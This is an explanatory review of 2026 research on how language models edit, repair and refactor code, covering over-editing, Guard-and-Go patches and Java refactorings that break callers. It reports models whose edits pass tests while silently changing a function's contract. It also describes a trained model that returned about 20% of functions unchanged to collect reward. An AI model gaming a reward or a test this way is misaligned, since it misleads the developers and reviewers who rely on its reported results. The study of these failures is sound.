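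GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 156 functions. One of the originals found the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying both taking and skipping each element, which produces 2ⁿ combinations on an increasing list of *n* elements. The model's version builds a table in about *n*² steps and ran more than 4,000 times faster. The difficult part of the proof was relating the table, which is indexed by position in the list, to the original's recursion, which tracks the last element taken. The median gain across all 189 functions was about 12%.

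Failing to find a proof is weaker evidence of an error than finding a mismatch. No proof can exist for the faulty `winner`, but a correct rewrite may also go unproved because its proof is too hard to find. The 33 functions without a proved improvement are therefore not known to be errors.

The method also has a narrow range because few everyday applications are written in Lean. Ye and colleagues therefore had agents translate existing C, C++, Go and Rust programs first. Across 40 programs, the translations passed 88% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. A proof about a translated function doesn't rule out errors in the translation. Even after optimisation, the Lean applications typically ran at about a seventh of the originals' speed.

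The study excludes functions that read files or use the network, because Lean doesn't define what those operations do. Exact equality is also too strict for some numerical code. Adding decimal numbers in a different order can change the last digit, which makes the proof fail even if the difference wouldn't matter to any caller.

*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) examines proofs that a program meets its specification, and notes that refactoring the program can break the proof while leaving the program correct.

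### Do benchmarks check what an edit should leave alone?

Most requests aren't refactorings. If a programmer asks for a new feature, some results should change, so a mismatch with the old version isn't necessarily a fault. The tests have to check that the model made the requested change and changed nothing else.

In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) started from a survey of more than 150 code benchmarks and found only two, CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench, that test edits to existing code using instructions written by people. They ran the tests from both benchmarks and recorded which lines of the solutions the tests executed.

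CanItEdit has 105 Python problems with a median of 13 tests each, and for the typical problem those tests run every line of the file. EDIT-Bench takes its 108 problems from programmers' everyday requests, which makes them more realistic, but it has a median of only 4 tests per problem, and they typically run only 40% of the file. Among EDIT-Bench's test suites with low coverage, 59% would not detect a change outside the part the model was asked to edit. That figure is partly a judgement, since the researchers used a model to help classify what the tests covered.

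In one EDIT-Bench problem, the model has to add dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model could add them correctly, silently change the sizes of other layers and still pass.

Models do remove things they should have kept. In another problem, when asked to add a `save_table` method to a class, five of the twelve models whose answers the researchers examined also deleted the existing `print_table` method.

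Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur want future benchmarks to test existing behaviour as well as the edit. Differential testing can supply some of those tests if it is limited to cases the request shouldn't affect. For example, if a model adds the optional `last` parameter to `due_dates`, a checker can run the old and new versions on thousands of inputs without supplying `last`, and every result should match. Calls that supply `last` have no old result to compare with, so someone still has to write tests for those.

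## Bug fixes that change more than the bug: an experiment with 400 Python functions

Fixing a single wrong number in a function should leave nearly all of its code unchanged. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, gave GPT-5.4 a Python function with an off-by-one error that a programmer could fix by changing one line. The model deleted five lines and inserted 60. Its version checked the inputs, converted their types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Both this version and the one-line fix passed all five of the function's tests.

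They then gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, each model's median repair inserted between 2 and 60 lines, and newer releases did not always make smaller edits than their predecessors. In the rest of the study, from September 2026, they measured over-editing across 400 functions and looked for ways to reduce it.

### Faults with a known smallest repair

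Over-editing is usually hard to measure because nobody knows how small the repair could have been. Zhu and colleagues solved this by creating the faults themselves. They took 400 working functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with solutions and tests, and altered one or two details of each through its syntax tree. For example, `<` might become `<=`, `range(n)` become `range(n + 1)`, or a sort run in the opposite direction. They kept an altered function only if it failed its tests.

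Undoing the alteration always repairs the function. About half of these repairs change a single token (a unit of Python such as a name, number, operator or bracket), 92% change at most two tokens, and none changes more than two lines. The functions average ten lines of executable code, so these repairs are much simpler than those most bugs in a large project require.

Each model received the faulty function, a description of the problem and the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." It was also told not to change the signature, default arguments or docstring. The experiment therefore shows what models do inside a function when they have to keep its interface. The word "complete" may have encouraged some additions, since most of the functions weren't missing anything.

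### Measuring the excess

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one piece of code into another. Zhu and colleagues divide it by the token count of the longer piece, which gives a number from 0 to 1. If *C* is the faulty function, *G* the known repair, *M* the model's repair and *d* the distance, the excess is

*d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

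Suppose a faulty function has 50 tokens and the known repair replaces one of them. The repair's distance from the faulty function is 1/50, or 0.02. A model returns a version with 80 tokens that differs from the faulty function by 45 insertions, deletions and replacements. Its distance is 45/80, or about 0.56, so the excess is 0.54. A model that replaced only the faulty token would have an excess of 0.

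The calculation covers only the function body and ignores comments and formatting. It measures only the size of the change, and a model could score 0 by changing the wrong token, so the averages include only repairs that pass the tests. A second measure, cognitive complexity, increases with every branch or loop, and increases more when one is nested inside another.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether these numbers match what programmers care about by showing three experienced developers 100 pairs of repairs. Both repairs in each pair fixed the same function and passed its tests. Where a majority had a preference, they found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review in 95% of cases and more faithful to the original in 97%. They chose the repair that added less complexity only about 70% of the time.

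A high excess doesn't always mean that a model did something wrong. A reviewer examined 100 passing repairs with high scores and found unnecessary edits in 79, valid alternative fixes in 17, and 4 unclear cases. This was only one person's judgement, but it suggests that about one in six high scores come from legitimate repairs.

### Results by model

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 settings, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two. The table shows nine of them, all with reasoning. For the last two columns, the researchers also asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible.

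| Model | Passed | Excess | Passed, keeping code | Excess, keeping code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.06 | 92.0% | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.07 | 93.0% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.10 | 87.8% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.14 | 87.7% | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 0.15 | 89.0% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.27 | 77.0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.30 | 83.3% | 0.16 |
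| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.39 | 81.0% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.44 | 78.5% | 0.23 |

With the plain request, the mean excess over all 50 settings was 0.195. For a 100-token function, about the median here, this means changing roughly 20 more tokens than necessary, or more if the function has grown.

Zhu and colleagues stress that a model can repair many functions and still over-edit. GPT-5.5 passed 82% of the tasks but did about four times as much excess editing as Claude Opus 4.7. Across the table, though, the models that changed the least code also tended to repair the most functions. Some of the extra edits may have broken functions that a smaller change would have fixed.

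Neither reasoning nor larger model size reliably reduced the excess. With the plain request, reasoning slightly reduced it for most of the models compared, but GPT-5.5's excess barely changed and its repairs became more complex. When the request asked models to keep the original code, reasoning made Grok 4.3's edits smaller and DeepSeek V3.2's larger. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which ranges from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally repaired more functions, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

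Edit size also depended on the kind of fault, not just its difficulty. Models repaired 87% of the faults in list slices such as `x[a:b]`, a higher rate than for other faults that prompted large edits, but the average excess for slice faults was 0.35. Zhu and colleagues suspect that models add safety checks because a one-token indexing error looks like a sign that they are missing.

### What the extra code does

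To see what the large repairs contained, Zhu and colleagues made 2,000 faulty versions of the functions and gave each one to five models. Of the 10,000 repairs, 8,195 passed the tests, and 530 of those had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 sorted these 530 repairs into categories, and a repair could belong to more than one.

| What the repair did | Share of 530 | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Added broad checks or fallbacks | 64.2% | A small fix to a check on numeric data came with JSON parsing and handling for several new input types |
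| Rewrote how the function processes data | 63.2% | Explicit loops and dictionaries replaced a simple count of fruit |
| Changed outputs, side effects or mutation | 34.7% | A log with one record per line became a single JSON array |
| Added features | 23.6% | A plot gained a curve, a legend and a grid |
| Added backup resources | 3.2% | A hard-coded list of common words served as a fallback |

The 34.7% are the most serious for callers, because these repairs changed the function's contract. In the log example, the function recorded processor use in a file. The fault was in a condition, some timing arithmetic and a line index, but GPT-5.5 also changed the file's format. The tests still passed, even though the change would have broken any program that read the log line by line.

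Smaller repairs also changed contracts. GPT-5.5 labelled all 8,195 passing repairs and found a contract change in 1.6% of those with no excess, 18% of those with an excess of up to 0.1, and between 29% and 36% of those with a larger excess. In total, it found changes in about 1,600 repairs, roughly a fifth of those that passed. Only about 190 of these were among the 530 largest repairs, so a reviewer who examined only very large edits would have missed most of the contract changes.

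The estimate of a fifth is rough. Five models independently labelled a sample of 500 repairs, and they agreed less about contract changes than about any other category, probably because it is often unclear what a function's contract covers.

### Asking the model to keep the original code

The simplest remedy was to add "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. This reduced the mean excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and the added complexity by 27%. The excess fell in all 50 settings, and the pass rate rose in 40 of them, by 2.3 percentage points on average.

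One likely reason the restriction produced more working repairs is that a model that keeps more of the code has fewer chances to break it. Keeping the original code was also safe in this experiment because it was correct apart from the inserted faults. A programmer fixing a real bug can't be sure the rest of the code is correct.

Stricter wording reduced the excess further. With Qwen3-14B, the original clause cut it from 0.123 to 0.074. Asking for the smallest possible patch cut it to 0.035, and a limit of three changed lines cut it to 0.024. The pass rate stayed between 79% and 81%.

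Other experiments show that asking for minimal changes sometimes means fewer repairs work. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 this instruction when it repaired Python and Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. On Python, the share of repairs that were both correct and no larger than a reference repair rose from 52% to 63%, and slightly more repairs worked. On Verilog, that share rose from 2% to 22%, but the share of all repairs that worked fell from 70% to 56%.

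Even when asked for minimal edits, models may change a lot of correct code. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) inserts up to four single-line bugs into a program and measures the precision of each repair, which is the share of edited lines that were necessary. A model that fixes two one-line bugs by editing ten lines has a precision of 20%. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed about 76% of the tasks, but their precision was 40% and 72%, respectively.

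Newer models did better on a second set of bugs, which could span several lines. GPT-5.5 passed 84% of these tasks with 61% precision, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 85% with 78% precision. Such scores depend partly on the instruction to make minimal edits. When the researchers removed it for a sample of the single-line bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points.

When models could try again after seeing the test results, they produced more working programs, but their precision did not generally improve. Even Claude Code, a coding agent that could run the tests, reached only about 50% precision. This is unsurprising, because test results show whether a program works, not which edits were unnecessary.

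The extra edits can also introduce new faults. The researchers inspected a sample of failed repairs that included some correct edits. In 39% of these repairs, the model had fixed every inserted bug but broken something else.

### Training a model to make smaller repairs

An instruction works only if someone remembers to include it, so Zhu and colleagues tried to train the habit into Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They compared four training methods, using 4,141 faulty programs.

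Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the known smallest repair. In rejection sampling, the model generates eight repairs for each program and is trained on the three working ones closest to the known repair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same eight repairs but trains on pairs, making the smallest working edit more probable and the largest less probable.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates 16 repairs for each program and a formula gives each one a score, called its reward. Training then makes repairs with above-average scores more likely. A repair that fails the tests scores −0.2, and a repair that passes scores

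0.1 − excess

A working repair as small as the known one scores 0.1. The 80-token repair in the earlier example has an excess of 0.54, so it scores 0.1 − 0.54 = −0.44. Any working repair with an excess above 0.3, including this one, scores lower than a repair that doesn't work. Most programmers would rather have a bulky fix than a broken one, so this reward suits only programs known to have a tiny repair.

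The next table compares the methods on the kinds of fault used in training and on 20 new kinds. One new kind swaps `break` and `continue`, the mistake that caused the sketch.dev outage. The last column shows the change in the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which it originally scored 32.6%.

| Method | Passed, familiar faults | Passed, new faults | Excess, new faults | General programming |
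|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to undo the faults it had seen. It passed fewer than half of the tasks with new faults, so its tiny excess was calculated only from the repairs that worked. DPO and reinforcement learning repaired about the same share of new faults, but reinforcement learning did so with about half the excess and without damaging the model's general programming ability. When Zhu and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, the results were almost as good. They conclude that making small edits is mainly a preference, which a model can acquire without learning a new skill.

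The trained model also made smaller repairs in Java, although all its training programs were in Python. On real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java projects, the average repair fell from 52 edited tokens to 35, while the pass rate barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the average fell similarly, from 40 edited tokens to 35, with a pass rate of about 15%. Models of this size can fix few real bugs, so the comparison is based on a small number of successes.

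Ordinary reinforcement learning for code rewards only correct results, which may be one cause of over-editing. When Ke and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B this way on Verilog, the share of repairs that worked rose from 57% to 68%, but the share that worked and were no larger than the reference fell from 37% to 8%. Their own reward also penalises large edits, but only once enough attempts at a program succeed. With it, 69% of repairs worked, and nearly all of those were no larger than the reference.

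Supervised training can also work better than the collapse on new faults suggests. *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares each faulty program with its fixed version and gives extra weight in training to the tokens the model should copy. Relative to ordinary fine-tuning, this increased the first-attempt success rate on Java bugs by up to 66% and reduced the average edit size by up to 33%.

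In one of their examples, the reverse of the sketch.dev mistake, a Java loop used `break` where it needed `continue`, so it stopped at the first option it should have skipped. A comment beside the line described the correct behaviour. Without extra training, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B rewrote the condition, moved another statement and failed the tests. After ordinary fine-tuning, it corrected the keyword but added an unnecessary check for empty values. After the weighted training, it changed only the keyword.

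### Code that another model wrote

Teams often use several models, so one model may have to edit code that another wrote. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested in *CROCODIL* whether this leads to larger edits. They took functions from pull requests to Rust projects and had each of five models write its own working version of the original code. Each model then made the change from the pull request in every version, including its own.

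Each edit received a size score from 0, for the smallest edit any of the five models made on that task, to 1, for the largest. Qwen3.5 averaged 0.24 when editing its own code and between 0.27 and 0.38 when editing the other models' code. The four open-weight models made larger edits to another model's code than to their own in 14 of 16 comparisons, although only 7 of the differences were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only closed model, showed no such pattern.

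Some of the extra edits were stylistic. In a function that Qwen3.5 had written, Olmo3 7B renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td` while making an unrelated change.

With a detailed instruction to leave names, control flow and error handling alone, Olmo3 7B made slightly smaller edits to code from three of the models and larger edits to code from the other two. Olmo3 7B was weaker than most of the models in Zhu and colleagues' table, and the tasks were harder than undoing a one-token fault.

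Zhong and colleagues then trained Olmo3 7B with a reward that multiplies two scores. The first falls as an edit grows relative to the developer's. The second is 0.2 if the code compiles, plus up to 0.4 for tests that passed before the edit and up to 0.4 for tests of the new behaviour. Because the scores multiply, a small edit that breaks the code completely gets no reward. Training roughly halved the size of the edits and, on code from the other four models, increased the share that passed every test.

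However, a model that often gets the edit wrong can score well under this formula by changing nothing. A perfect edit of the same size as the developer's scores about 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. An unchanged function that still compiles scores almost 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, because it passes all the old tests and none of the new ones. The trained model returned about 20% of the functions unchanged.

The trained model also missed some necessary changes. In one task, the type `LexError` had become `Reject` elsewhere in the project, and the function had to use the new name. The untrained model made the replacement, but the trained model kept the old return type and made a different change that nobody had asked for.

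### Code that should have gone

Over-editing mostly takes the form of added code, and models also tend to keep code that a repair ought to remove. Suppose British customers report that a shop's prices have lost their pence. The cause is an obsolete line that rounds every price, and a developer deletes it:

```diff
 price = base + tax
-price = round(price)
```

A model might instead make an exception for the case in the report:

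```diff
 price = base + tax
-price = round(price)
+if currency != "GBP":
+    price = round(price)
```

A test with a British price passes after either repair. With the second one, customers who pay in euros still lose their cents.

Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, call this pattern "Guard-and-Go". They compared five models' patches with the developers' own on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. A model classified 29% of the patches that passed the tests as keeping the code the developer had removed and adding a condition or bypass around it. Even on the 197 issues that all five models solved, the patches left in place about 30% of the lines that developers had deleted. The models had usually edited the right file, so failing to find the code explains only part of why they kept lines that developers deleted.

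For 34 issues where deletion was a large part of the developer's fix, the researchers added a check that fails if the old code is still there. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, passed the original tests in 63% of attempts, but only 42% of attempts passed both the original tests and the new check. Some of the rejected patches may have been valid repairs, since the check requires the same deletion the developer made.

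The researchers removed that uncertainty with 200 tasks that asked only for a deletion from one file. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 79% of them correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol 74% and the weakest of the twelve models 18%. When models failed, they usually left in place some of the code they were supposed to delete. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told exactly which lines to remove, it almost never left any of them in place, but its success rate rose only to 80.5% because it often deleted or changed other code as well.

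Training on deletions produced a similar trade-off. Adding about 12,800 deletion examples to a 7-billion-parameter model's training data reduced incomplete deletions from 80% of tasks to 67%, but about half of that gain was offset by a rise in attempts that removed the right code and then damaged something else. The model also solved more issues on SWE-bench Verified, 30.7% compared with 25.4%.

### When a larger edit is better

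Some of the code that counts as excess in these experiments could be useful. The function in the opening example may well fail on missing values, and GPT-5.4's version masks them. If the data comes from outside the program, a check there could prevent a worse failure later. But a new check can also break a caller, as the check for a `count` of 0 did in `due_dates`, and a model given only one function can't determine whether such a caller exists.

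A larger edit may also fix a second bug. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports that, of the working repairs with low precision that were inspected, 1.9% had lost marks for correcting real faults in the reference solutions. That share is small, but older production code probably has more faults than BigCodeBench and similar collections, which consist of short programs that people have already checked.

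Programmers have long argued for tidying code while they work on it. One commenter in Hacker News' *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*, a discussion of an earlier account of Zhu and colleagues' research, recalled the advice to "refactor as you go" and said people seldom followed it. Now that models do it, the drawbacks are becoming apparent. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a review of 296 agent-written pull requests that had passed their tests. Maintainers accepted far fewer than the test results implied, partly because the code was too verbose. A model could offer its improvements as a separate change, as the Linux maintainer wanted for the missing marker, so the reviewer could accept the bug fix without them.

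Over-editing may also be becoming less common. In the same discussion, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he hadn't seen it in Claude Code or Codex for quite a while, and noted that the study's prompts appeared to be eight months old. This is one user's impression, but newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the most recent in Zhu and colleagues' table.

A small diff can still be unsafe. Only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's passing Guard-and-Go patches were larger than the developer's, so a limit on patch size would have let most of them through, even though they left the old code in place. A limit could also block necessary changes. When a function's name or return type has to change, every caller that depends on it has to be updated too, and the smallest diff would leave those callers broken.

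## Java refactorings that change signatures other files rely on

Changing one parameter of a method can stop all its callers from compiling, and in a large project those callers may be spread over dozens of files. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had five models refactor Java files linked to the rest of their projects, then ran automatic checks for changes that could cause problems elsewhere in the project. The checks labelled 93.8% of the refactorings high risk but detected a broken caller in only 7.3%. Neither figure is a failure rate, and most of the difference between them comes from how the researchers defined high risk.

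### The files and the prompts

Waseem and colleagues chose ten files from each of 15 open-source projects, including the build tool Ant, the testing framework JUnit 4 and the general-purpose library Guava. Every file had at least one warning from PMD, a program that searches Java code for poor style and likely mistakes, and at least one feature that other code might depend on, such as a public method. The results therefore don't describe Java files in general.

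The researchers detected callers for 103 of the 150 files. The median file had one calling file, and the most heavily used had 181. File length correlated only weakly with the number of callers (0.22), so a programmer can't assume that a short file is safe to change.

The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each refactored every file twice, once from a single prompt and once through a multi-agent workflow with separate steps for planning, writing and checking the refactoring. Of the 1,500 attempts, 45 (41 of them by Qwen) didn't produce a complete file, which left 1,455 refactorings to analyse.

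Both methods gave the model the whole file, PMD's warnings and a description of the surrounding project, including which methods other files called and where. The single prompt told the model to keep all annotations, constructors, public methods and protected methods, which subclasses and code in the same package can use. The model could add private helper methods and simplify the code inside existing methods. Because the models had been given this information, a changed signature usually meant that a model had not followed its instructions.

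### From an edited method to a failing caller

A made-up example shows how the damage spreads and which checks can detect it. One file defines an `Invoice` class, and another calls its `total` method:

```java
// Invoice.java
public class Invoice {
    public long total(long net, int taxPercent) {
        return net + net * taxPercent / 100;
    }
}

// Checkout.java
long due = invoice.total(5000, 20);
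```

While tidying `Invoice.java`, a model adds a parameter that controls rounding:

```java
public long total(long net, int taxPercent, boolean roundUp) {
```

Java has no default parameter values, so every existing call now has too few arguments. Nobody has touched `Checkout.java`, but the compiler rejects it:

```text
Checkout.java:12: error: method total in class Invoice
cannot be applied to given types;
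  required: long,int,boolean
  found:    int,int
  reason: actual and formal argument lists differ in length
```

A signature change also affects the tests that call the method. *Unit Test Update through LLM-Driven Context Collection and Error-Type-Aware Refinement* (2025) reports the same compiler error in tests that models tried to update after a method's parameters had changed, because the models passed the wrong arguments.

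If `Checkout.java` belongs to another project that is already compiled, the mismatch causes no compile error. The program starts normally and fails when it reaches the call, because Java can't find a two-parameter `total`.

Waseem and colleagues looked for such changes with regular expressions (patterns that match text). Before each refactoring, their software listed the file's public and protected methods, constructors, imports, annotations, superclass and interfaces. It then searched for other files that mentioned the class and appeared to call one of its methods. In the example, it would record `Checkout.java` as a caller and `total` as a called method.

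After the refactoring, the software makes the same list again and compares the two. Here, the comparison shows that the signature of `total` has changed. A second check looks for methods that a known caller uses but that are missing from the new list. The two-parameter `total` is gone, so this check should report `Checkout.java` as a broken caller.

Finding callers by matching text is quick but unreliable. A file that imports `Invoice` and calls `cart.total(3)` might be counted as a caller even though `cart` isn't an `Invoice`. The search would also miss a file that handles invoices only through an interface called `Payable`, since that file may never mention `Invoice`. The Java compiler would avoid both errors because it determines every object's type, but the researchers didn't compile the refactorings as one of their checks. In *SWE-Refactor*, Xu, Yang and Chen (2026) found callers with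 Eclipse's Java analysis tools, which also resolve types.

The model could have avoided the problem without leaving `Invoice.java`. Java allows several methods with the same name and different parameters, so it could have kept the old one as well:

```java
public long total(long net, int taxPercent) {
    return total(net, taxPercent, false);
}
```

### The four risk classes

A refactoring is high risk if the comparison finds that it changes a method that a detected caller uses, changes a public or protected signature, removes a public method, or changes a constructor, package, annotation, superclass or interface. Waseem and colleagues also count a large change in the file's dependencies, which they measure by adding up the imports added and removed, the types the file has started or stopped using, and the change in the number of project files it depends on. A total of 5 or more makes the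 refactoring high risk. A detected broken caller also makes it high risk, although every refactoring with one was already high risk for another reason.

The remaining refactorings fall into three other classes. A refactoring is "low risk" if it meets the pipeline's conditions for safety, "review needed" if there isn't enough evidence that it does, and "inconclusive" if the evidence doesn't support any other class.

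| Class | Refactorings | Share of 1,455 |
|---|---|---|
| High contract or dependency risk | 1,365 | 93.8% |
| Review needed | 55 | 3.8% |
| Inconclusive | 27 | 1.9% |
| Low risk | 8 | 0.5% |

A separate behaviour indicator checks for changes to exception handling, conditions, important calls and code that a framework relies on. Of the refactorings, 290 (19.9%) failed this check. Unlike the fuzzing of Python functions, it doesn't run the original or the refactored code, so it can fail a rewritten condition that gives the same result on every input.

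The 7.3% with a detected broken caller amounts to 106 refactorings. Most broke five or fewer callers (28 broke one and 41 broke two to five), but 17 broke more than 20. The largest count was 42, for a refactoring of `IntMath.java`, Guava's class for integer arithmetic. The researchers kept the complete output for only 187 of the 1,455 refactorings and could not re-examine several of the largest cases. The software detected a mismatch in each of the 42 files, but nobody has confirmed that they fail to compile.

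Refactorings tended to break callers more often in files with more methods used elsewhere. Those that broke callers also tended to remove more PMD warnings, perhaps because long, untidy files have both more warnings to remove and more methods to break. Whatever the reason, a drop in warnings is not evidence that a file's callers still work.

### Why nearly everything was high risk

The researchers recorded the reasons for the label on all 749 refactorings from the multi-agent workflow and 115 from single prompts, 864 in total. One refactoring can have several reasons.

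| What the software detected | Share of 864 |
|---|---|
| Dependency total of 5 or more | 76.6% |
| Change to a method that a detected caller uses | 69.1% |
| Public or protected signature changed | 26.7% |
| Constructor signature changed | 16.0% |
| Public method removed | 9.5% |
| Annotation changed | 9.0% |
| Superclass or interface changed | 3.2% |

The most common reason for a high-risk label is the dependency total, which often has nothing to do with callers. A refactoring that only deletes five unused imports has a total of 5 and is labelled high risk, even though it cannot affect any other file. Replacing one wildcard import with four specific ones has the same effect. For 150 refactorings, the dependency total was the only reason for the label.

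Raising the threshold for the total to 10 lowers the high-risk share from 93.8% to 88.5%, and raising it to 20 lowers the share to 82.6%. The share stays high because most refactorings also count as high-risk for another reason, usually the second one in the table.

That second reason looks unreliable, because the warning probably appears whenever a file has detected callers, whatever the model changed. Of the 150 original files, 103 contain a method that a detected caller uses. With five models, the multi-agent workflow could produce 515 refactorings of those files, or 514 if the one incomplete attempt was among them. The warning appeared on exactly 514. Only 204 of the multi-agent refactorings changed a public or protected signature, so it is unlikely that the models changed a method with callers in all 514. In the 115 cases where the reasons are known for both the single-prompt and multi-agent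 refactorings of a file, either both had this warning or neither did, which also suggests that it depends on the file.

Waseem and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but they say that nobody has measured the precision of the high-risk label. Another of their results also suggests that the label depends mainly on the file. All five models produced a complete refactoring from a single prompt for 108 files, and on 99 of those files all five refactorings were labelled high risk.

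Between 39% and 51% of the 864 refactorings would still count as high risk if the two most common reasons for that rating were excluded. At least 333 changed a signature or constructor or removed a public method, and at most 106 others changed an annotation, superclass or interface. That is a large share, given that the models had a list of the methods other files used.

Far fewer refactorings had a detected broken caller than had a changed signature. In the multi-agent set, the counts were 49 and 204. Some of the changed methods probably had no callers in the project, and some changes are harmless to the callers that exist. If a model changes `taxPercent` from `int` to `long`, the call `total(5000, 20)` still compiles, because Java converts the smaller type automatically. (A caller that isn't recompiled would still fail, since compiled Java code looks for a method with exactly the old parameter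 types.)

The broken-caller count can also be too low. Guava, JUnit 4 and several of the other projects are libraries, so most of the code that calls them is in other people's projects, where this search couldn't find it.

### What the tests add

The researchers found relevant tests that they could run for 395 refactorings, all from the multi-agent workflow. The tests gave a clear result for only 65 of them. Sixty passed, including 50 high-risk refactorings, and 5 broke something that had worked before.

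A refactoring can be labelled high risk and still pass the tests. It can get the label because it deletes imports, or merely because it is in a file with callers, and neither would make a test fail. The tests also mostly exercise the edited class, so they may pass even if another file uses the class in a way that no longer works.

The 65 clear results may also come from the safer refactorings. The researchers ran the tests with Maven, a build tool that normally compiles a whole module before testing it. If a refactoring breaks a caller in the same module, compilation fails and no test runs. If the researchers counted some of those cases among the 330 inconclusive results, the 65 would leave out refactorings that broke callers. The 92% pass rate therefore can't be extended to the rest.

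### Did the multi-agent workflow help?

Waseem and colleagues compared the multi-agent workflow with the single prompt on the 705 file-model combinations where both produced a complete refactoring. Each method had 660 high-risk results. The workflow broke callers in 49 cases and the single prompt in 57, but the workflow failed the behaviour indicator more often, in 152 cases compared with 138. Neither difference was statistically significant.

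One likely reason is that the workflow didn't send the problems it found back to the model for repair. It could rerun the model if the file came back unchanged or the attempt failed, but it included refactorings with broken signatures in the results, along with a report of the problem.

Feedback made a clear difference in two other studies, both with older models. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to perform 1,099 refactorings that developers had made in Java projects. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled, its tests passed and the requested refactoring had taken place. The model succeeded 438 times with a single prompt, and 579 times when a second agent criticised each attempt and the first agent revised it. Some of the remaining failures were empty methods that compiled and passed the tests, so only the check for the requested refactoring caught them.

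*RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) started with refactorings by StarCoder2, 68.4% of which passed their tests. Simple automatic repairs, such as restoring deleted imports and adding missing brackets, raised the pass rate to 80.3%. Giving a model the error messages, the diff and up to ten attempts raised it to 93.4%. Incorrect or inconsistent renaming caused 15.3% of the original failures.

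The choice of model mattered more than the workflow in the October study, mainly because of Qwen. Qwen's multi-agent refactorings had no detected broken callers, while the other four models broke callers in 7% to 9% of theirs. Those four did not differ significantly from one another. Qwen also failed to produce a complete file far more often than the others, so the comparison leaves out many of the files that were difficult for it.

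### The lower figure from REFINE

Two months earlier, the same three researchers had published *REFINE*, a multi-agent system for refactoring Java files, and tested it on the same 15 projects. In that test, 118 of 1,350 refactorings (8.7%) failed to preserve public method signatures. This rate is well below the 26.7% in the October study, but the two experiments differed in several ways.

| | *REFINE* (August) | Waseem and colleagues (October) |
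|---|---|---|
| Files | 450, sampled by length and number of PMD warnings | 150, chosen for PMD warnings and links to other files |
| Models | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 | The same three, plus DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus |
| Project information in the prompt | The file itself and the public interface to keep | Also callers and dependencies |
| What the check covers | Public methods | Public and protected methods |
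| Refactorings that failed it | 8.7% of 1,350 | 26.7% of 864 |

The definitions probably explain most of the difference. *REFINE* gives a specific explanation for 75 of its failures, and in all 75 the model had removed a public method. The October study counted removed public methods separately and found them in 9.5% of refactorings, which is close to 8.7%. If the August check mainly detects removed methods, the two studies nearly agree, and a method that keeps its name but gains a parameter may have passed the August check.

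The choice of files may account for some of the rest, since the October files had to have links to other code and the August files didn't. The rate of signature changes was no lower in October, even with the extra information about callers, but there were too many other differences for the comparison to show whether that information helped.

The August system also checked that a refactoring kept at least 85% of the original methods. This check would reject a refactoring that deleted half of a class's methods, but a class with 20 methods could lose three and still pass, even if other files called all three.

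The August experiment also compared the multi-agent system with direct prompting on 150 of the files. The system preserved public signatures in 92.0% of cases, compared with 75.1% for direct prompting. It also made much smaller edits, with a median of 14 lines added or removed compared with 65. In October the workflow made no difference, but the single prompt in that experiment contained the same project information and preservation rules as the workflow. The direct prompt in August contained little more than the file and a general instruction to preserve public interfaces. The explicit list of what to keep may therefore have helped more than the division into agents.

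At least one other August check needs examining before anyone relies on it. The check, which looks for lost assertions and similar calls, passed exactly 257 of 450 refactorings for each of the three models. The identical counts are suspicious because the models edited in quite different ways, with Gemini deleting the most code and Claude splitting the most methods.

### When the model can edit the callers too

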